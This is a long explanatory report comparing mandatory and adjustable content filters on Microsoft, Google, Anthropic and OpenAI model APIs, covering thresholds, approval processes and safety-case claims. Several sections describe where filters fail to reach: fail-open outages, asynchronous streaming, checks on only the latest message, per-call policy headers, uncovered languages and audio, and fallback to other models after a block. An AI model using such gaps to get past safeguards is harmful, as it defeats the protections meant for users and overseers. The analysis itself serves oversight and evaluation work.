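# Mandatory content filters on AI model APIs: what customers can change and what providers can claim

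## How a filter on an API call works, and what it means that it cannot be switched off

A mandatory content filter is a program that an AI provider applies to its customers' requests, or to the model's answers, whether or not the customers want it. The provider runs the model and sells access to it through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another. The customer is usually a business, such as a bank with a chat assistant or a school with a tutoring app. Its software sends text to the provider's computers and receives text back. Classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories such as "hateful" or "harmless") check both the request and the answer, and can block either.

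Customers can adjust or disable some of these filters but cannot switch off others. Providers cite the mandatory ones when they argue that a powerful model is safe to sell. How far a filter supports that argument depends on where it runs in the API call, what it does when it flags content, and which parts of it the customer can change.

### The path of a call

The provider's servers first authenticate a call by checking its API key, a secret string that the customer's program attaches to identify its account. They reject calls without a valid key. The key identifies whoever pays for the call, who is rarely the person typing into the customer's app. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recommends but does not require that customers add a "safety identifier" to each request. This code stands for one end user, so OpenAI can block that person without cutting off the whole business.

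Next, the input filter classifies the prompt. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through a cloud service called Azure OpenAI. If the filter there classifies a prompt at a blocked level, the call fails with an HTTP 400 error, the generic code for a bad request, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The customer's program receives a short message citing Microsoft's content management policy instead of an answer.

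If the prompt passes, the model writes its answer and the output filter classifies that too. Many applications stream the answer, showing it piece by piece as the model produces it. Microsoft sends out segments until the answer ends or a classifier detects blocked content, so a user may read part of a reply before it breaks off. According to the technical paper *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs an output classifier that scores the reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and halts generation when the score crosses a threshold. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets customers either hold each chunk of text until the scan finishes or send it at once and scan in the background, as described in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Scanning in the background adds no delay, but inappropriate text can reach the user before the scan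 finishes.

Running a large classifier over all traffic takes a lot of compute. *Exstill* finds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen everything with a check that takes little compute, then use a stronger one to judge what the first flags. These checks increasingly also cover tool calls, the requests an AI agent makes to other software, such as a search engine or a database. Microsoft offers filters in preview for both what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool sends back.

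An API call returns either an answer or a block notice, and the notice does not always look like a failure. When a classifier at Anthropic blocks a call, the API returns a successful response, HTTP 200, with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that monitoring based only on error rates will miss these blocks.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

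A classifier typically outputs a score. OpenAI's moderation classifiers score each category from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes these scores as calibrated to the likelihood that the content belongs in the category. The threshold is the score at which the filter blocks.

Suppose a filter scores ten requests, three of them harmful. The harmful ones get 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95. The seven harmless ones get 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.65. The request that scores 0.65 is a nurse's question about which dose of a drug is fatal. Blocking a harmless request is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a miss.

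| Threshold | False positives (of 7 harmless) | Misses (of 3 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. No setting brings both to zero, because the nurse's question scores higher than one of the harmful requests. Only a classifier that ranked the requests differently could avoid both kinds of error. In *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, a help page for its testing tool, OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to reduce the amount of harmful content it misses.

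A score of this kind measures confidence that content is a violation, not how bad the content is. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* calls these probability and severity. For example, a friendly insult can be very likely to count as harassment but do little harm, while a medical discussion that mentions violence can be unlikely to be a violation but severe if it is one. A filter that sets its threshold on probability will therefore block different requests from one that sets it on severity.

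A classifier's training examples affect which mistakes it makes. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its early moderation model. The team sampled real traffic, scored the samples with the current model, and had people label a mixture of random samples, samples with high scores, and samples with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This found up to 22 times as many examples of rare kinds of harmful content as random sampling alone. An earlier version had classified the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team countered this with artificial sentences that paired the same insults with groups of people and with objects such as a black blanket, to teach the model that neither a mention of a group nor an insult is enough on its own to make a sentence hateful.

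Harmful requests are also rare, so even a small false-positive rate can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Among the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guard model, flags 7.0% of harmless turns and misses 11.5% of harmful ones on a Russian-language robustness test. At those rates, a filter screening a million requests, 400 of them about self-harm, would catch 354 of the 400 and miss 46. It would also flag about 70,000 harmless requests, nearly 200 for every harmful one it caught. The two figures come from different kinds of text, so this is an illustration, not a forecast for any real service. Still, it shows why a provider that filters all traffic needs a far lower false-positive rate. In Anthropic's evaluation of its classifiers, as *Exstill* reports it, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic,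 which would still mean 3,800 more refusals per million requests.

### What a filter is not

Developers also train the model to decline harmful requests or, as OpenAI did with the "safe completions" of GPT-5, to give as much help as it safely can. In either case, the model's response reaches the customer as ordinary text. A filter runs outside the model, so the provider can change it without retraining. Anthropic lists classifier blocks and the model's own refusals as separate events with separate formats.

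Customers cannot always tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model itself. In the support thread *Azure OpenAI*, Yoshioka (2025) reported that a model on Azure refused the name of a Japanese sweet, dorayaki, when he wrote it in one Japanese script but accepted it in another, though he had turned every content filter off. A Microsoft support moderator said the "likely" cause was the model's built-in refusal behaviour, which the filter settings do not change, but he offered no test of this. The response also had the status "incomplete", which is odd for a refusal written by the model, so a filter outside the customer's settings remains a possible cause.

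A moderation tool, unlike a filter, leaves the customer to act on the score. OpenAI's tool is free, and a customer can send it text separately or request scores along with a generated answer. In the second case the model still generates normally, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. If the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after it is complete. A customer who never calls the tool gets no protection from it, so OpenAI's *Safety best practices* treats it separately from the safeguards OpenAI applies itself.

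Abuse monitoring tracks a customer's behaviour over time and mostly acts afterwards. At Microsoft, classifiers flag content, other software looks for patterns of use, and staff may then review what was flagged and contact the customer. Microsoft skips the human review for customers it has approved for modified monitoring. Monitoring can also block requests, as a filter does. Under the process it introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI classifies requests by risk but returns an error only when an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends that organisation's access to the model. A single dangerous request can pass through such a system and still count against the account that sent it.

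### From optional tool to built-in filter

The first filters for large language models were advisory. In 2021 OpenAI offered developers a classifier that labelled text 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe, as a developer's tutorial, *Getting Started with the OpenAI API and Node.js/JavaScript*, shows. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Other languages and unsafe completions*, "generally" recommended that developers not show users text labelled 2, but the API did not enforce this.

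Microsoft took a different approach when it began to resell the models. It launched Azure OpenAI in November 2021 for invited customers only, and in *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* it promised filters that customers could adapt to their business, along with monitoring for misuse. By May 2022 the service had a built-in system against sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI work for Azure, said in Microsoft's *Build* announcement that the company was not judging what people may post online: "we don't think our AI system should generate this type of content." That August, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced OpenAI's free Moderation endpoint in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, but it still left developers to decide whether to block content. When Azure OpenAI opened more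 widely in January 2023, Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access to large advanced AI* described filters that "constantly monitor" both inputs and outputs.

### Why a provider wants a filter that customers cannot remove

Markov and colleagues noted early on that providers want assurance that their models will not produce forbidden content, while customers want to control content to suit their own products. The most formal version of this assurance is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and AI developers have taken it up since 2024.

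*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out one common format for a safety case, made up of claims, evidence, and arguments that show how the evidence supports the claims. It starts from a broad claim and divides it until each part is specific enough to test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts from the claim that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set level. For a filter, one smaller claim might be that it checks every request, supported by system logs. Another might be that it stops nearly all attempts to obtain weapons instructions, supported by tests with hired attackers. The argument must then explain why other attackers are likely to fail if the hired ones did.

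A safety case must also specify the conditions under which its argument holds, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls its scope. This is difficult for a provider because it sees requests and answers but usually cannot tell whether a nurse or a teenager is typing, whether a person checks each answer before anyone uses it, or whether the customer has added a moderation tool. If customers could remove the filter, a claim that relied on it would hold only for those who kept it, and the provider would need separate evidence about the rest. A filter that works the same way for everyone lets one argument cover customers whose applications the provider has never examined.

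Safety engineers would ask for more than this. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to make the case for safety at release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. A filter placed around a finished model is a release-stage measure, so their objection applies to any safety case that relies on it alone.

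### Degrees of control, and three meanings of "always on"

Customers have three degrees of control over filters. A fixed filter has no setting that lets customers weaken or disable it. Google says its protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons work this way. An adjustable filter has a threshold that customers can change without asking the provider, as with Google's harassment and hate speech filters. An approval-gated filter can be weakened or disabled only if the provider agrees. Microsoft, for example, requires approval to turn off its main content filters. A single service often gives customers different degrees of control for different types of harm.

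Providers also use "always on" loosely, and the phrase can describe three properties, none of which implies another. The weakest is that the filter runs on every call, which it can do without blocking anything. With the setting BLOCK_NONE, Google still calculates and returns safety ratings but blocks no answers based on them, while OFF turns off the ratings too. Microsoft's "annotate" action likewise labels content and lets it through.

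A stronger property is that the filter blocks everything that reaches its threshold, on every call. An outage can prevent this, just as a setting can. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* calls a system fail-open if it lets traffic through when its filter fails, and fail-closed if it stops all traffic. Azure OpenAI is fail-open for the model's answers. Microsoft states that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", and the customer learns of it from an error message inside a response that otherwise looks normal. So a customer who cannot switch the filter off may still occasionally receive unfiltered text.

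The third property is that the customer cannot change the threshold. If a customer can set a filter to stop only content with the highest rating, the filter can block reliably on every call and still let a great deal through. The provider can still change the threshold or replace the classifier. OpenAI warns users of its moderation tool that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies based on particular scores may need recalibrating when it does.

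## Which filters Microsoft and Google let customers change

Microsoft and Google both publish their filter settings in detail, but they differ in what they let customers change. Microsoft blocks four broad kinds of harmful content by default. Any customer can partly loosen those filters, but loosening them further requires approval. Google leaves its adjustable filters off unless the customer turns them on, and it also applies a narrow set of protections that no customer can change.

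### Microsoft's categories and severity levels

Azure OpenAI is now part of Microsoft Foundry, which also offers models from other developers. Microsoft has renamed its content filters "guardrails". They cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a classifier rates text in each category as safe, low, medium or high in severity. By default, the filters block prompts and answers rated medium or high, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

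Microsoft defines every level with examples. Under violence, a graphic scene in a novel rates low if it does not glorify what it depicts. Instructions for hurting a person or damaging infrastructure rate medium, and terrorist propaganda or plans for a bombing rate high. Under self-harm, a message in which someone describes their own struggle and asks for help rates low, advice on how to injure oneself rates medium, and instructions for suicide rate high.

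Under Microsoft's definitions, a customer that blocks only high-severity text allows text that explains how to hurt someone. The default setting can block legitimate material, because medium-severity violence includes references to the Holocaust and known mass shootings even when the text does not endorse them. Microsoft also lists history and education as safe contexts, so the filter could allow or block passages from a school's history tutor, depending on how the classifier rates each one.

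Microsoft puts weapons under violence and child sexual abuse material at the high level of the sexual category, and it lists no category for cyberattacks. It lists no separate fixed filter for child sexual abuse material among its default policies, where it states that "all safety policies are configurable". The mandatory part of Azure's filter is therefore a minimum level of blocking in all four categories, which applies until Microsoft approves an exception.

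### How far any customer can go

Customers choose a threshold for each category, and they can choose differently for prompts and for answers. A publisher of crime fiction could accept medium violence and still block sexual content from low upwards. Microsoft offers five settings:

| Lowest level blocked | What gets through | Who may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safe | Every customer |
| Medium (default) | Safe and low | Every customer |
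| High | Safe, low and medium | Every customer |
| None ("No filters") | Everything | Approved customers |
| None, with labels ("Annotate only") | Everything, with a severity label | Approved customers |

Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* explains that with "annotate only", the labels give the category, the severity level and whether the filter blocked the text, so an approved customer can write its own rules based on them.

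Microsoft customers without approval cannot delete the four harm controls, but they can replace a control with one that has a different threshold. The default set, DefaultV2, is locked, so a customer that wants other thresholds must create a new set and assign it to a model. Only staff with the Foundry Account Owner role or higher can do this.

The setting names are easy to misread. Each setting is named for the lowest severity level it blocks, so "low" is the strictest. Microsoft reverses this in its overview of guardrails, where it labels low "least restrictive" and high "most restrictive", although it correctly explains in the same table that low flags content at low severity and above. In its setup guide, Microsoft advises customers to start strict by choosing "higher severity thresholds", which would have the opposite effect.

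At least one customer seems to have made this mistake. The support thread *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026) describes a forensic engineering firm whose assistant searched the firm's own case files. The violence filter kept blocking factual accident reports, such as those involving forklifts. JDA had set every category to low and asked how to get approval for less filtering. The moderator who replied for Microsoft agreed that standard customers cannot turn the filter off completely, and suggested summarising the reports in more abstract language before passing them to the assistant.

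The moderator did not mention that low is the strictest setting. Moving the violence filter to high, the loosest setting available without approval, might have solved the problem, since Microsoft's definitions place mentions of violent acts and death "at low intensity" at the low severity level. This is a guess, because nobody in the thread posted the severity ratings. The firm had probably not tried the high setting, so the thread is weak evidence that the filter interferes with such work at that setting.

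### Asking Microsoft for approval

Customers who want to turn the filters partly or fully off apply through a Microsoft form called "Limited Access Review: Modified Content Filters", or "Modified Guardrails" in newer documents. Azure Government, a separate cloud for US public bodies and their contractors, has its own form.

Microsoft considers applications only from customers and partners that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible program. Account teams are the sales and support staff that Microsoft assigns to selected customers. Microsoft also has other requirements, which it does not specify in its registration guidance.

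This shuts out most small companies, at least for now. By December 2025 Microsoft was telling customers that it was "not possible to become a managed customer". In another support thread, *Azure OpenAI API*, Bell (2026) describes how the rule affected his startup, which handles sensitive material. The startup had already relaxed its filters to block only high-severity text, but in April 2026 the filter blocked a prompt in which his team could find none. They removed every passage that anyone might misread, and the filter blocked the prompt again.

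Bell then applied for modified guardrails. Microsoft rejected the application within days. It gave the reason as "Unmanaged" and said it could not accept applications for managed status. Bell called this "a serious blocker" for a company that had been building its product for a year.

The stated reason concerned the startup's status as a customer, not what it planned to do or how it would protect its users. One refusal does not show how Microsoft judges applicants who have an account team, and Microsoft's guidance does not explain this either. Customers may also struggle to find the application form. The moderator in JDA's thread said no public form existed yet, although Microsoft links to one.

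Customers must apply for approval on a separate form to change abuse monitoring. Microsoft restricts this approval to the same groups of customers and warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off. If a customer has switched off its filters, Microsoft therefore still monitors its traffic for misuse unless it has also agreed to change that.

### Where Microsoft's filters do not reach

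A customer without approval cannot set a threshold looser than "high". Even so, the filter may not check all the text the customer sends and receives, or may not check it in time.

**Different filters for single calls.** A customer sets up its own copy of a model, called a deployment, and assigns a set of filters to it. The customer's software can replace that set for a single call by attaching a header, x-policy-id, that names another set. Microsoft returns an error if the named set does not exist. The header can only select sets that the customer has created, so it should not let an unapproved customer go below the usual minimum. An auditor cannot tell from the deployment's settings alone which filters a particular call went through, because the header may have replaced them. The header does not work for chats that include images, and the default filter applies to those.

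A chat application usually sends the whole conversation with every call, including the developer's instructions and the earlier questions and answers. According to Microsoft, the input filter checks only the latest user message for the four harms. In an ordinary chat, the filter has already had a chance to check each earlier user message when it was the latest. But it may miss a harmful purpose that becomes clear only over several messages, though the output filter still rates the answer.

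In its default streaming mode, Azure OpenAI holds text back until the filter has checked it. Microsoft estimates that each point at which guardrails run adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Customers who find this too slow can choose the asynchronous filter, which sends text to the user immediately and checks it in parallel. Microsoft first offered this mode only to customers approved for modified filters. It later opened the mode to all customers in *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters*, warning that users may see some harmful text before the filter reports a violation.

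**Audio.** Microsoft says it exempts the prompts and answers of "audio models such as Whisper", OpenAI's system for transcribing speech, from filtering. But its list of default policies exempts only Whisper and gives other audio models the same medium threshold as text. A company building a voice assistant would have to test which description applies to its model.

**Languages.** Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Customers get the same settings in other languages, such as Swahili, but Microsoft warns that the quality may vary.

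**Agents.** Customers can also attach guardrails to an AI agent, but only if it was built in Microsoft's agent service. This feature is still in preview. The agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model and the agent have different violence thresholds, and only the agent's applies. Nothing in that example scans the agent's calls to other software for violence, because the developer did not add a check there.

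Microsoft makes several other filters optional for every customer. The most important for safety is Prompt Shields for direct attacks, which checks for jailbreaks, or prompts written to make a model break its rules. It is on by default. A related filter, off by default, checks for indirect attacks, which are instructions that a third party has hidden in a document or web page the model reads. It works only if the developer marks which parts of the prompt are documents.

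Two more filters, both on by default, catch known text, such as song lyrics, and code that matches public sources. The main constraint on turning them off is legal. Customers must keep some of these filters on in certain uses to be covered by the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output. Filters for personal information and for "groundedness" (whether an answer matches the source documents) are in preview and off by default.

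### Which other models on Azure carry the same filters

Microsoft divides the models in Foundry into those it sells directly and those from "partners and community", which it treats legally as other companies' products. The filters come with the models Microsoft sells directly. Microsoft's setup template applies the same four categories and medium default to models from OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral AI, Cohere, AI21 Labs and Core42. A customer that switches from an OpenAI model to a DeepSeek model in this group keeps the same kind of filter.

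Claude is in the partner group. In late 2025 Microsoft told customers that Foundry provided no built-in content filtering for Claude models at deployment, and advised them to set up their own. By June 2026 the Claude models on Foundry included Claude Fable 5, which Microsoft described as having additional classifiers on inputs and outputs. Those classifiers came with the model and were not part of Microsoft's guardrails.

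Whether a customer can change the filters can depend as much on how they deploy a model as on who made it. With a serverless deployment, Microsoft runs a model from its catalogue and the customer calls it without reserving any computing capacity. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* lists the same four categories for these deployments, with a default setting of medium for text and low, which is stricter, for images. The customer can switch the filter off for any endpoint, either when deploying the model or later, with a toggle in the settings, and Microsoft doesn't mention any need for approval.

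Filtering on a serverless deployment also depends on which API the customer's software uses to call the model. The filter runs with Microsoft's Model Inference API, but customers that use a different API get no filtering unless they add it themselves. These instructions apply to Foundry's older "classic" portal. They are hard to reconcile with the guardrails overview, where Microsoft says that only approved customers can turn guardrails off for the models it sells directly. Under the two documents, customers may need approval to turn off filters on one kind of deployment but can freely adjust filters built on the same classifiers on another. The claim that "Azure filters its models" is therefore too broad to be useful unless it specifies the model and the type of deployment.

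### Google's adjustable filters

Google sells access to its Gemini models mainly through the Gemini Developer API and Google Cloud's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). Firebase, Google's service for building apps, connects to both. The two channels have similar but not identical filters.

Google lets customers adjust filters for four categories of content across its APIs. Harassment covers threats, bullying and abuse aimed at a person. Hate speech covers attacks on people for attributes such as race or religion. Sexually explicit content covers pornography and other references to sexual acts. Dangerous content is the broadest category and includes illegal goods, weapons and self-harm. Microsoft treats self-harm as a separate category. Firebase also lists a category for content that misleads voters, available on some models and in some regions. On the Developer API, customers can also adjust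 a filter for jailbreaks, according to Google's *Safety settings*.

According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for Cloud customers, an answer gets a probability score and a severity score in each category, both between 0 and 1. Google then converts each score into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high.

Customers can choose among three thresholds that block something:

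- BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE allows only negligible ratings.
- BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE allows negligible and low ratings.
- BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH allows everything except high ratings.

Google's sample code instructs the model to be as mean as possible and to list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. Google gives the answer a harassment probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, and rates both as medium. The sample uses the strictest threshold, so the filter blocks the answer. The medium threshold would also block it, but BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH would let it through.

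The result can also depend on which score the filter uses. By default, the Cloud API blocks an answer if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the threshold. Customers can set it to use probability alone, as the Developer API always does. Another of Google's samples has a hate speech probability of 0.11 (negligible) and a severity of 0.28 (low). At the strictest threshold, the Cloud API's default method would block that text, but a filter based on probability alone would allow it. A developer who moves an app from one API to the other may therefore see different answers blocked, even with the same threshold.

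The other two settings, BLOCK_NONE and OFF, block nothing, and only BLOCK_NONE still returns the ratings. Google recommends BLOCK_NONE for customers that want to feed the ratings into their own moderation system. On the Cloud API, though, Google doesn't let some users choose BLOCK_NONE on models in general release, while OFF needs no permission. This seems odd, because BLOCK_NONE is the setting that gives customers information about harmful text. The Developer API's current list of thresholds includes off but not BLOCK_NONE.

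Google also sets the adjustable filters to OFF by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models on both channels. This differs from its earlier PaLM models, for which an older version of Google's *Safety settings* describes six adjustable categories that, by default, all blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. The current version attributes the new default to "the model's inherent safety", meaning that Google expects the model's training to prevent most harmful answers without a filter.

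The defaults matter because many developers never change them. Azure OpenAI has four filters active by default, while Gemini applies only the fixed layer and the model's own refusals. A novelist's writing app could therefore produce graphic violence on Gemini without any change of settings, unless the model refused. On Azure, the developer would first have to relax the violence filter, which might still block some high-severity scenes.

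Google reminds customers who loosen the filters that its Prohibited Use Policy still binds them. The policy is a contractual limit on what the app may do, and the filter settings don't enforce it.

### What Google keeps fixed

Google names two filters that customers cannot adjust or switch off. The first blocks child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content in prompts and answers. The second blocks answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as bank account numbers or national identity numbers. Microsoft's filter for personal information is optional and off by default.

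On the Cloud API, a call that triggers the first filter returns the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT, and an answer that triggers the second returns SPII, short for sensitive personally identifiable information. Blocks by the adjustable filters return SAFETY, so developers can tell whether a different setting could have prevented a block. When a filter blocks an answer, Google deletes the text from the response. According to Google, the model receives no feedback, so it cannot take the block into account and try again.

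On the Developer API, a blocked call instead fails with an HTTP 400 error and a code such as "safety", "jailbreak" or "prohibited_content". Google lists no code there for personal data. Google says in its Firebase documentation that all requests pass through both fixed filters, so the personal data filter may well run on the Developer API under another code, but Google does not say which.

Google also describes the extent of the fixed layer in several ways:

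| Where Google describes it | What customers cannot turn off |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Filters for child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information |
| Gemini Developer API | Protections against "core harms", with child safety as the example |
| Firebase, opening summary | Protections against "severe harms", with child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples |
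| Firebase, list of fixed filters | Filters for child sexual abuse material or other prohibited content, and for sensitive personal data |

Only the Firebase summary mentions cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Google omits both from its list of fixed filters further down the same document. This matters because a provider arguing that a powerful model is safe to sell would most want to cite protections against these two threats.

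Google says its "built-in core protections" apply to all prompts and responses. This suggests a filter, but it could also describe training the model to refuse. The difference matters for safety claims because a filter can still catch an answer after someone gets the model to write it.

Google gives no block code for either protection. It says PROHIBITED_CONTENT on the Cloud API "usually" means child sexual abuse material, but doesn't specify what else it could mean. The boundary with the adjustable filters is also unclear, since their dangerous content category covers weapons too. Developers cannot tell from these documents which questions about explosives the fixed layer would block and which it would leave to that adjustable filter, which is off by default.

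### When the filters change

Google promises not to update the adjustable filters for a Gemini model after releasing it, though it may use new versions for future models. A customer's tests of its app against those filters should therefore stay valid for as long as it uses the same model. The drawback is that Google cannot improve the filters against a new kind of misuse until customers move to a newer model. Google does not mention the fixed filters in this promise and may update them at any time.

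Azure customers have less information about filter changes. In January 2026, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (Lee, 2026) reported that certain Korean messages at LG Electronics, previously blocked as high-severity violence, were suddenly passing with a rating of low, although LG had not changed its settings. One of the messages asked for the latest news about information technology. Lee asked whether Microsoft had altered the classifier and whether customers could see a history of such changes.

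A week later a Microsoft moderator posted a summary that described the problem as sensitive prompts getting through, recommended filter settings that blocked them, and recorded that the customer considered the case resolved. The moderator did not say whether the classifier had changed or provide a history of changes. If the classifier changed, it probably improved, since a question about technology news is not violent, and Korean is not one of the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested the classifiers. Lee had also asked about two versions of the default filter, so a difference between them may be the cause instead. In either case, a customer that had built its error handling around the old ratings learned of the change only from its own traffic.

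### How much the documents can prove

Settings documents are good evidence of which filters a provider offers, what the defaults are and who may change them. If Google writes that no customer can disable a filter, it has made a public commitment that customers and regulators can hold it to. The documents are much weaker evidence that the filter runs as described, and almost no evidence of how much harmful content it catches.

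The documents also contain errors about the settings themselves. Microsoft's reverse the labels and give two accounts of audio models. Google's Cloud documentation gives OFF as the default in one place, but its instructions for calling the API directly still list BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE. A developer who read only those instructions would think a filter was running when it was not.

Customers can check some of this themselves by sending a test prompt that exceeds one of the thresholds and looking for a block in the response, as Microsoft suggests. A block shows that the filter worked for that prompt, on that deployment, at that time. To measure how often the filter fails, customers need many prompts of known severity in every language the app serves. They cannot run even the simple test on some fixed filters, because they cannot lawfully send real child abuse material to see whether Google's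 filter blocks it.

The examples in the documents do not help much either. Microsoft's example of a blocked request is a sentence about chopping tomatoes to practise "knife skills". This may be a joke or a real false positive that someone at Microsoft found. Only a test on the live service would show which.

The table below lists the settings as the two companies describe them. "Any customer" means that the customer needs no approval.

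| Filter | Default | Who may change it | How far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Blocks medium and high | Any customer, up to a limit; approved customers beyond it | To high only; with approval, to labels only or off |
| Microsoft: the same four on serverless deployments (classic portal) | Text: blocks medium and high; images: blocks low and above | Any customer | Off |
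| Microsoft: jailbreak attempts | On | Any customer | Off |
| Microsoft: indirect attacks | Off | Any customer | On |
| Microsoft: known text and public code | On | Any customer | Off, with possible loss of copyright cover |
| Microsoft: personal information, groundedness (preview) | Off | Any customer | On |
| Google: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content | Off since Gemini 2.5 | Any customer | Any blocking threshold or OFF; BLOCK_NONE restricted on Google Cloud |
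| Google: jailbreak attempts (Developer API) | Off since Gemini 2.5 | Any customer | Any blocking threshold or off |
| Google: child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content | On | No customer | Fixed |
| Google: sensitive personal data in answers | On | No customer | Fixed |
| Google: cyberattacks and dangerous weapons (Firebase summary only) | "Always active" | No customer | Fixed; Google does not say whether this is a filter |

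## Fixed filters against weapons and cyberattack misuse at Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon

Microsoft's content filters have no category for cyberattacks, and Google mentions its protections against them in only one summary. Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more about how they restrict this kind of misuse. Anthropic blocks individual requests, which another of its models can often then answer. OpenAI mostly tracks suspicious activity over time and suspends access when there is too much of it. Both companies relax these controls for customers they have vetted. Amazon sells both companies' models through its cloud, where one company may run the model while another decides on exemptions.

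### What Anthropic's classifiers block

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that scan requests and answers in real time, and at first these covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Level 3 is the set of precautions Anthropic requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's advisers thought a model would add to this danger mainly by helping someone through a long project, over many exchanges. So Anthropic did not design the filter to block single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, though it often blocks them.

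The filters now cover more models and more subjects. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Fable is the most capable family that Anthropic offers to everyone, and Haiku is the smallest. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, as described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When a classifier blocks a request, the response usually gives one of five categories:

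- "cyber" covers help with malware or with exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system.
- "bio" covers biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods.
- "frontier_llm" covers work that could help someone develop a competing AI model.
- "reasoning_extraction" covers requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning as part of its answer.
- "general_harms" covers everything else in Anthropic's usage policy that the classifiers look for.

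The third and fourth categories protect Anthropic's business at least as much as the public. Anthropic says its commercial terms restrict work on competing models. It gives no reason for guarding the model's reasoning, but a rival could use that text to train its own model. Anthropic does give a safety argument for restricting competitors. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes its announcement of Fable 5, in which Anthropic wrote that enforcing its terms through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms." That may be true, but a company that only wanted fewer competitors would adopt the same filter. Neither category adds much to an argument that a model is safe from misuse for weapons or cyberattacks.

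These two filters can also block requests from ordinary software. Many developers ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, so they can check how it reached the answer. Anthropic lists such a field among the common causes of a "reasoning_extraction" block. It advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead, or to read the summarised reasoning that the API can return separately.

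### What a blocked customer receives

A classifier can stop the model before it writes anything or partway through its answer. If the model hasn't written anything, the customer gets an empty response with the category and a one-sentence explanation, for example that the request could enable cyber harm. The request still counts towards the customer's rate limit, and in some categories Anthropic charges for it. If the model is stopped partway through, Anthropic says to discard the partial answer. A coding tool that kept it might save and run an incomplete script.

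Sending the same request to the same model usually produces another refusal, but a different Claude model can often answer it. Anthropic used to leave this to developers. In Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, it suggested that they write code to detect a block and retry on the older Sonnet 4. The API can now do this itself, through a feature still in beta:

1. The customer adds a fallback setting to the request. It can name up to three models from a list that Anthropic permits, or choose "default" and leave the selection to Anthropic.
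2. If a classifier blocks the request, the API runs it on the next model. In default mode, Anthropic picks that model according to the category of the block. Some categories, including "reasoning_extraction", have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands.
3. The response names the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another.
4. For about an hour, the API tries to send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model, if they also have fallback turned on.

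If the customer streams the answer, the second model continues from the text the first had written; otherwise, it starts from the beginning. The second model can also refuse, and if it is overloaded, the customer gets the first model's refusal. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, but an API customer that sets up no fallback gets only the refusal.

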